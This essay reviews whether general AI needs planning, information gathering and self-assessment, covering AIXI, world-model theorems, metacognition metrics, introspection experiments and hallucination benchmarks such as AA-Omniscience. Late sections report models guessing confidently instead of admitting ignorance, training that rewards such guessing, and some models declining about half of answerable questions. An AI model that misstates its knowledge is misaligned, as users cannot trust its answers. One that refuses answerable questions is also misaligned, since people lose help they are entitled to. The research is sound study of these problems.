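In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 every turn. A second explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, and the second catches up only at turn 640. Whether exploring was intelligent therefore depends on how long the agent has. Legg and Hutter leave that to each environment, which determines how much reward is available early and how much late.

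Their measure also sets no minimum score that an agent must reach to count as general. It can support the claim that planning and well-judged exploration raise a general agent's score, but without such a minimum it cannot show that an agent lacking them fails to be general.

### The ideal agent and its blind spot

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Hutter explains the construction in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He starts from a rational agent that knows exactly how its environment works, and replaces that knowledge with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. On every turn, AIXI does the following:

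1. It gives each computable environment a probability, starting from the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula and updating them on everything it has observed.
2. It considers all the ways in which its future actions and the environment's responses could unfold, and how probable each is.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, observes the result and starts again.

No computer can run this procedure, but it shows what perfect use of evidence would involve. Planning is the second step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that information gathering needs no step of its own, because an action that is likely to reduce AIXI's uncertainty leads to better choices later and so already has a high expected reward. AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment, since it does not seek novelty for its own sake.

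AIXI is only partly capable of self-assessment. It tracks its uncertainty about the world exactly, but it has no uncertainty about its own reasoning, because by definition it never miscalculates. It also cannot represent itself as part of the world, since it is incomputable and considers only computable environments. Genewein and colleagues count this as a shortcoming of the theory, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that belong to the world they reason about. A real system forgets, takes shortcuts and makes errors in long calculations, so it has a reason to doubt its own answers that the ideal agent lacks. A theory of ideal agents will therefore tend to understate the need for self-assessment.

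AIXI can also stop exploring too early. Hutter conjectured that its average performance over time would approach the best possible in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. It stops when the reward it would give up by trying something new outweighs what it expects to gain from learning. If the untried action was the best one, AIXI never finds out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a simplified case where the agent has to explore early in its life, but after an exploratory move at turn 100 or later, another one is too unlikely to gain more reward than it gives up.

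How badly this turns out depends on the agent's starting probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how an unlucky choice can keep AIXI in a mediocre routine forever, as long as the routine yields tolerable rewards. If AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from the routine will end all future reward, it never departs and so never makes the observation that would correct the mistake. Like the repair system with its 0.99, it reasons perfectly from confidence that it should not have had. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that AIXI offers only a "relative theory of intelligence", which depends on the starting probabilities.

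One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* shows that an agent guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in every environment has to keep trying things, and where traps exist it will eventually fall into one it cannot leave. A general agent has to stop exploring at some point, and the theory doesn't determine when without assumptions about what kind of world the agent is in.

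### Agents that reach many goals must contain a model of their world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough variety of goals with several steps must have learned a model of its world. For such agents, the proof rules out an approach that the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation.

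Researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues mean something narrow: an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each next state. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
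- The agent sees the complete state.
- The agent does not act at random. The same history and the same goal always produce the same action.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or any either-or combination of such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have, so δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

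Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the environment's probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.25 when the agent can handle goals of 10 steps, 0.07 at 100 steps and 0.02 at 1,000. Agents that can handle longer goals, or fail less often, must therefore contain a more accurate model.

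The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot presses a worn button that sometimes releases a latch. Its first move commits it to one of two goals, that the latch will open at most k times in 20 presses or that it will open more than k times. A competent robot has to choose the more likely one. If it chooses "more than 6" when k is 6 but "at most 7" when k is 7, the latch opens roughly 35% of the time, since 7 out of 20 is 35%. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model from the robot's behaviour alone.

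It is essential that the task has several steps, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can do its job perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

#### What the theorem implies for the three abilities

For planning, the theorem establishes only that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish that the agent uses the information in that way. A table of ready-made responses would satisfy the theorem without any planning, but it would soon become too large to store. In a world with 20 states, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten visits, if states can repeat. An agent that handles all of them presumably works out at least part of each route when it needs it, although this is a practical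 argument that the theorem does not cover.

The link with one part of self-assessment is clearer. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, it has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding the engineer. Its behaviour must reflect, among other things, how often its own actions succeed. In that sense it has to know what it can do, though the theorem has no bearing on whether a system can tell that an answer it has just given is wrong.

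The case for information gathering is weaker still, because the theorem does not address where the model comes from. Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained an agent on records of random moves, so the agent never chose what to observe. It failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about success, but they could still recover a model whose average error shrank as the agent mastered longer goals. Training can evidently supply a world model to an agent that gathers no information independently. Richens and colleagues do expect that some learning while acting will be necessary in environments where a good enough model can't be learned beforehand.

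Cifuentes later extended the theorem to agents that act at random and to worlds they see only partly, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes acknowledges that the extended theorem oddly applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to hidden states and the agent can reach one without noticing. The result no longer holds if the goals refer to what the agent observes. The guarantee is therefore least helpful in worlds where agents most need to look for information.

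### The human example

Psychologists reached similar ideas from observation. John Flavell, who introduced the term metacognition in the 1970s, described an experiment in which children studied a set of items until they were sure they could recall them all. When the children said they were ready, the older ones usually were and the younger ones usually were not. The younger children had weaker memories, but they also misjudged how much they knew and stopped studying too soon.

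Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed in 1990 that thinking happens on two levels. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of foreign words, and the meta-level holds a simplified model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. DeepMind's framework also uses both terms. In this scheme, information gathering depends on monitoring, because learners decide what to study next based on their sense of what they have not yet learned.

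Human reliance on these abilities does not establish that a general machine would need them, because humans are the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. A single example cannot separate what is necessary for general intelligence from what is merely human. People also sleep, forget most of what they read and can hold only a few items in mind at once, but nobody lists these traits as requirements.

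#### An attempt to filter out what is merely human

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts that the field has only one example of general intelligence to study and proposes four criteria to deal with this limitation. A candidate requirement must be necessary for any general intelligence, not follow from another requirement, belong to its own level of description, and have support from at least two independent fields of research. Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and reduces thirty candidates to twenty-three.

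Three of the twenty-three come close to the abilities discussed here: a self-model, curiosity, and a long time horizon for planning. Bakshi examines six others in depth and describes the remaining seventeen, including these three, as candidates that still need fuller investigation.

The criteria are sensible, but they do not solve the problem. The first restates the question, since a researcher still has to find out whether a system without the ability could be general. Requiring independent support helps less than it appears to, because anthropology, law and economics all study people, so even when they agree they provide only one example, the human species.

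A general intelligence may need to explore, but it does not need the human motive of curiosity. Bakshi defines curiosity as exploration for its own sake, without external reward, and many psychologists would call that central to human learning. AIXI explores only when it expects the result to bring more reward later, yet no agent scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. Exploration can be separated from its human motive in a mathematical argument because such an argument does not start from people.

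#### Is human intelligence general at all?

A second objection is that humans are not an example of general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom they call the strongest human chess player, plays worse than an ordinary chess program, which they take as evidence that humans in general are bad at chess. Legg and Hutter made a milder form of the same point in 2007, when they called much of the human brain "quite specialised" for processing information from the senses.

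In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to an earlier version of the argument. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

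Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction. This weakens any argument that requires the whole human profile, but it weakens the case for the three abilities much less. They write that much of what people mean by "do anything" consists of planning and making decisions under uncertainty. In place of AGI, they propose a system that learns useful tasks quickly and becomes better at them than people. They recommend world models because these let a system simulate and therefore plan.

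They also point out that planning is intractable in the worst case, so no system can plan well in every possible environment. A practical system must decide where careful planning is worth the effort, which takes some judgement of how hard a problem is likely to be. Their objection is therefore also a reason for self-assessment.

### Could a system succeed by other means?

Even if people need these abilities, a machine might not. Legg and Hutter allow that intelligence could result from capacities that humans lack. Goldfeder and colleagues reject checklists of competencies and would instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks. On this view, examiners should test what a system achieves rather than which faculties it has.

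The objection succeeds only against examiners who insist on a human mechanism, such as Nelson and Narens's two levels. If an examiner defines the abilities by behaviour, an alternative method that produced the right behaviour on every kind of task would count as the ability.

Testing outcomes also has its own weakness, because luck can affect the result. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and hands over the note if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, but this time the questioner shoots them. Somebody who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A few results reveal little about intelligence, so an outcome test has to cover many varied situations.

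A test of general intelligence must include the right tasks. If every task states all the relevant facts, a system that never looks for information can get full marks and still fail in a workplace where many facts are missing. Testing the three abilities separately helps to predict such failures. Burnell and colleagues likewise see cognitive tests, which help explain why a system fails, as complementary to tests on real work, which inform decisions about whether to deploy it.

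### What survives the objections

The arguments support requiring each ability under certain conditions. A system needs to plan if its tasks require giving something up now for a later gain. It needs to gather information if something important is hidden, training has not supplied it, and a mistake would be worse than the effort of finding out. It needs to assess itself if the value of gathering information varies from case to case, or if its own reasoning is fallible. Designers of a narrow system can avoid all of these conditions by choosing tasks that do not impose them, but a system that has to handle most of what people do will meet them constantly.

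None of these arguments establishes how strong the three abilities must be. The median adult is a convenient standard of comparison, but decision theory gives no special reason to choose it, and a system whose mistakes are more serious than people's might need to judge itself better than people judge themselves. The arguments also don't establish whether the system must supply the abilities itself. In the repair example, the system gains the full 9 if a supervisor tells it what to check first.

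## How can one measure whether a system knows its own limits?

The overconfident repair system skipped a worthwhile check because its evidence did not support its estimate. An evaluator rarely knows what probability the evidence supports, and a single right or wrong answer reveals little about whether 70% confidence was reasonable. Evaluators therefore measure self-assessment by comparing confidence with results over many questions.

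### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three systems answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. System A states 90% confidence in every answer and System B states 60%. System C states 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To find the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence and measures the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. A has one group, with a gap of 0.3, and B has one group, with no gap. C has a gap of 0.2 on six answers and 0.3 on four, so its error is 0.24.

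B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its four errors. Finding them requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cutoff. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. C orders all of them correctly and scores 1, while A and B tie on every pair and score 0.5, the same as guessing. If C had stated 85% for one of its wrong answers, it would have ordered six pairs incorrectly and scored 0.75.

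The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. C's right answers contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and its wrong ones (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 each, so its Brier score is 0.06.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 |
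| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes how to split the Brier score into three parts. The first is the variance of the results, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three systems. Poor calibration adds 0.09 for A, nothing for B and 0.06 for C. The third part, resolution, is subtracted. It measures how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels, and is 0.24 for C and zero for the others. Because the score includes the variance of the results, it also depends on skill. A system that got 95% of questions right and always stated 95% confidence would score 0.05, slightly better than C, even though it could not pick out any of its errors.

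A user who believed System A would expect nine right answers but get six, and could not tell which to check. A user can trust B to forecast how many answers in a similar batch will be right, which may be enough to decide whether to use it. A user can trust C to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. Checking every answer below 50% would catch all four errors, but the user should not take "30%" to mean that three in ten such answers are right.

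Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. Relabelling A's 90% as 60% turns A into B, but no relabelling can make either discriminate, because each gives right and wrong answers the same number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) calibrated OpenAI's GPT-4o by dividing the raw scores behind its probabilities by 4.1, a constant they had chosen using 1,000 separate questions. Its calibration error was then 0.046. Such a correction may fail on questions unlike those used to choose it, which is a serious limitation for a general system.

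### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Discrimination also depends on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task. The person's right answers are lucky guesses, so no amount of self-knowledge could distinguish them from the wrong ones. A system with a low AUROC may therefore be poor at judging its own answers, or it may have had little evidence to go on.

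Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which first measures skill at the task. Suppose a system has to decide whether somebody has deleted a "the" from a sentence. Its skill is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of altered sentences that it calls altered, F is the share of intact sentences that it wrongly calls altered, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve in standard deviations. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

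The measure of self-knowledge, meta-d′, comes from the confidence ratings:

1. The evaluator counts how often each rating accompanies a right answer and a wrong one.
2. Signal detection theory predicts the same counts for ideal observers of different skill, who use all their evidence when they rate their confidence.
3. The skill of the ideal observer whose counts fit best is the system's meta-d′.

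Meta-d′ and d′ have the same unit, so the evaluator can divide the first by the second. If the system with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means that 30% of the evidence behind its answers is missing from its confidence ratings.

The correction can reverse a comparison. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging whether sentences were positive or negative with Mistral-Medium-2508 judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. Mistral had the lower AUROC but the higher ratio, meaning that it had less evidence to work with but used a larger share of it. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found that AUROC and meta-d′ both rose steeply as tasks got easier, while the ratio fell slightly. Rahnev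 also found that 50 answers per person were too few for a reliable result and recommended at least 100, so the ten questions in the example would be too few to rank real systems.

The ratio applies to fewer tasks than AUROC because it requires a choice between two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that open-ended questions offer no such choice, and applying the formula to them anyway pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the system knows about itself. Cacioli instead measures how much the confidence values reduce uncertainty about which answers are right, as a fraction of the total uncertainty. On this measure, System C scores 1 and the other two score 0. The measure ranked Cacioli's four small models in the same order as AUROC, so its practical advantage is still unproven.

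All these measures also depend on correct grading. An earlier version of Cacioli's study reported that confidence was more informative in less accurate models. But the automatic grader had marked many right answers wrong when they came inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected this, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

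### Four ways to obtain confidence

The simplest way to measure a system's confidence is to ask the system to state it. This works with any chatbot, but models tend to use only a few values, and answers given the same value cannot be ranked by confidence. Cacioli cites a finding from *Rescaling confidence* (Dai, 2026) that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

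An evaluator can also measure confidence from the model's token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator uses the probability of the chosen option's number. On an open question, the evaluator averages over the whole answer, so the result partly reflects how natural the wording is. Some companies do not release these probabilities. They are also less useful for models that reason before answering. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that these models were usually almost certain of the final token by the time they produced it.

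Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. If a model gives the same date in eight of ten attempts, its confidence in that date is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a mistake the model makes every time will look like certainty.

Finally, an evaluator can let the system decline to answer and record when it does so. When Kumaran and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose among four options, it answered 63.7% of questions correctly. When they let it abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. The confidence they had measured beforehand predicted whether it would abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. However, the prompt had urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.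 Abstention rates therefore reflect both self-knowledge and caution.

Ackerman's Delegate Game gives the model a reason to use its confidence well. The model sees how often a teammate has been right, then answers each question or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. A model that knows its limits should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Even with this incentive, a model's disposition affects its choices, since some models were reluctant to delegate to a teammate with a perfect record.

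These methods do not all measure the same thing. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was worse than its token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but still helped predict when the model would abstain after they controlled for those probabilities.

### Before, during and after a task

A system can inspect an answer it has already given when rating it, but to predict success before starting, it has to rely on what it knows about the task and its own abilities. Psychologists test this kind of prediction in people with judgements of learning, in which people study a list of word pairs and predict which ones they will recall. In a "feeling of knowing" test, described in *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?*, people who cannot recall an item predict whether they would recognise it.

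An evaluator can score an AI system's predictions with the same measures if the system makes a separate prediction for each task. Fleming and Lau warn that a single overall self-rating, such as seven out of ten for memory, cannot distinguish general overconfidence from an inability to tell good performance from bad. On short questions, it is also hard to separate predictions made before answering from judgements made afterwards, because a model may partly work out its answer before producing any text.

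Testing whether a system notices an error midway through a task requires something other than confidence ratings, so *The neurological implications of metacognition* lists error-awareness tasks separately. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 5 of a 40-step job and reports 20% confidence at the end. The low rating is sensible, but it comes 35 steps too late. An evaluator could plant errors at known steps and record how many the agent catches, how quickly it catches them, and how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms matter because an agent that doubted every step would catch every error.

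### Self-access or learned self-description

A model can do well on all of these tests without using any internal signal of its own reliability, because its training text contains many statements about what people find difficult and what AI models do badly. For example, a model trained on statements that language models are poor at arithmetic may correctly state low confidence on arithmetic questions.

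Ackerman found signs of such borrowed beliefs. Several models delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. To isolate the models' own confidence, Ackerman controlled for topic, question length and human ratings of difficulty, and for some models also for their estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, confidence still predicted delegation in many models, but only weakly.

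Servajean and Servajean argue that only the outcome matters to users, not the process that produces it. That is reasonable as long as the system and its tasks stay close to those tested. But a description of the model learned from old text will not change when developers retrain it, and a general system will face tasks that nobody has described. Researchers have therefore looked for facts about a model that it could report only by using its own internal state.

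#### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. A typical task was to predict the second character of the first model's reply to a given prompt. Both models trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so if the first model predicted itself more accurately, that would suggest it had information the examples did not contain. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. The method failed on longer outputs such as stories.

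*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that two models may differ in many ways, so any model resembles itself more than it resembles another. A near-identical model is therefore a fairer observer. With that control, Song and colleagues found no sign that models' judgements about grammar and word prediction drew on special access to their own probabilities. They did no extra training and used different tasks, so their result does not directly refute Binder's, but it rules out the simplest interpretation of it.

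A second experiment by Binder and colleagues is harder to explain by similarity. They retrained a model to change its behaviour, without teaching it anything about the change, and its self-predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. The model may have silently worked out its reply and then read off its second character. That would be real access to its own processing, but it would be of limited use for knowing what it can't do, because a system can predict exactly what it will answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

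Another way to rule out learned descriptions is to give a model traits that no text could contain. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly generated amounts. The models then reported those weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

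#### Changing the internal state

Researchers can also alter a model's state directly and see whether its report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the experimenter added the activity pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes named the concept. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern.

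Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four openly available models still often reported tampering, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They had detected something odd rather than a change somebody had made to their internal state. Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would not prove self-monitoring, since a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold could achieve one.

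Settling that question requires evidence about the mechanism. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, not to be inferred from the model's earlier output, and to come from a representation of that state. The study found internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it reports the intervention occurred. This is some of the evidence Singh and colleagues had asked for.

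In a comparable experiment on confidence, Kumaran and colleagues extracted an activity pattern that distinguished high from low confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. A memorised description of what language models find hard would not by itself explain the difference, because the questions stayed the same. However, Kumaran and colleagues allow that the confidence signal may be a direct by-product of producing an answer, with no separate process monitoring it.

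## How well do current systems judge their own knowledge and abilities?

By 2022, researchers had evidence that the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers can help identify its errors. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the largest model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct.

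Kadavath and colleagues also tested models on open-ended questions. They showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and it worked better when the model could see several of its other attempts at the question. They then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained this way on trivia could partly predict their success at mathematics and coding, but with poor calibration. The predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer.

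The 2022 results apply mainly to models that had only learned to predict text. Training a model further to follow instructions and please its users can worsen its calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before that training and 0.074 after it. People now mostly read a model's text, never seeing the probabilities behind it, and give it whole tasks to do. So it matters more whether a system says when it doesn't know something and can tell which tasks are beyond it.

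### Factual questions with a penalty for wrong answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that rewards models for admitting ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one question, which asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that it is better to admit it does not know than to answer wrongly.

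A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, while an abstention or a partly correct answer scores 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The table combines the November 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues with figures for newer models from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This October 2026 revision dropped questions that most models had come to answer easily. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

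| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | ≈22% | 64% | ≈43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | Original | 67% | ≈24% | 73% | ≈43 |
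| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | Revised | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. General ability did not predict scores well. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's broad index of intelligence but badly on this test because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better than several newer and generally stronger ones.

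The best models have since improved mainly by knowing more. Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but was more likely to guess when it lacked the right answer. The two models' hallucination rates are not strictly comparable, since the questions that Fable 5.1 could not answer were fewer and presumably harder. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November, had the highest net score of any model on the revised set. It still answered wrongly more than half the time when it did not have the full answer.

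Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on the revised benchmark, at 4%. A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, so these results don't show that the two models are the best judges of their own knowledge.

Suppose two models could each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly if they had to answer them all. The first answers those 60 correctly, gets 4 others wrong and declines 36. It gave wrong answers to 4 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is 10%. The second also gets 4 wrong, but it declines 20 of the questions it could have answered correctly. Its rate is 4/60, or about 7%, which is lower even though it judges its own knowledge less well. Net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, ranks the models correctly, at 56 for the first and 36 for the second.

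LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. The top three net scores were 67, 65 and 64, all from Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so neither of the Gemini models can have scored above 64. Since the Gemini models had a hallucination rate of 4%, they answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. They may know less than Fable 5.2, or they may decline questions they could answer. An evaluator could find out which by requiring them to answer every question.

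Some models are too cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how much models know about people, places and other entities, GPT-5 Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B showed equal knowledge, each describing 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Nearly all of that difference came from Llama declining more often.

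### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the resulting model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

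Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing, as a student does in a multiple-choice exam without penalties for wrong answers. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks therefore reward guessing.

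OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering pays when

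p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% confident and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 for one that is 70% confident, so the first should answer and the second should decline. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

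AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5 and is lenient for many uses. If the deduction were 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Fable 5.1 would drop from 43 to about −4 on the original questions, slightly below the score of a program that never answered. This recalculation is harsh on both models, since they might have declined more often if their instructions had mentioned the larger penalty.

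The penalty also can't correct bad confidence estimates by itself. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. In training, however, these losses would push it to become less confident, which ordinary grading never does.

### Have grading and training changed?

Some evaluators have changed how they grade. Besides AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis now runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to an answer containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. But in November 2026, *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of models built for Arabic, observed that most benchmarks still count only correct answers and so reward guessing.

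Developers can evidently train models to abstain. When set to think at length, all six Jais 3 models, from the smallest to the largest, usually abstained when they could not answer a factual question, in both Arabic and English. Two of the three leading models in the same comparison nearly always guessed. Google's models have also improved considerably. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues cited Gemini 2.5 Flash as a knowledgeable model that hallucinated too much to be reliable, and a year later two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark. The figures don't show how Google achieved this or whether it got the idea from Kalai and colleagues.

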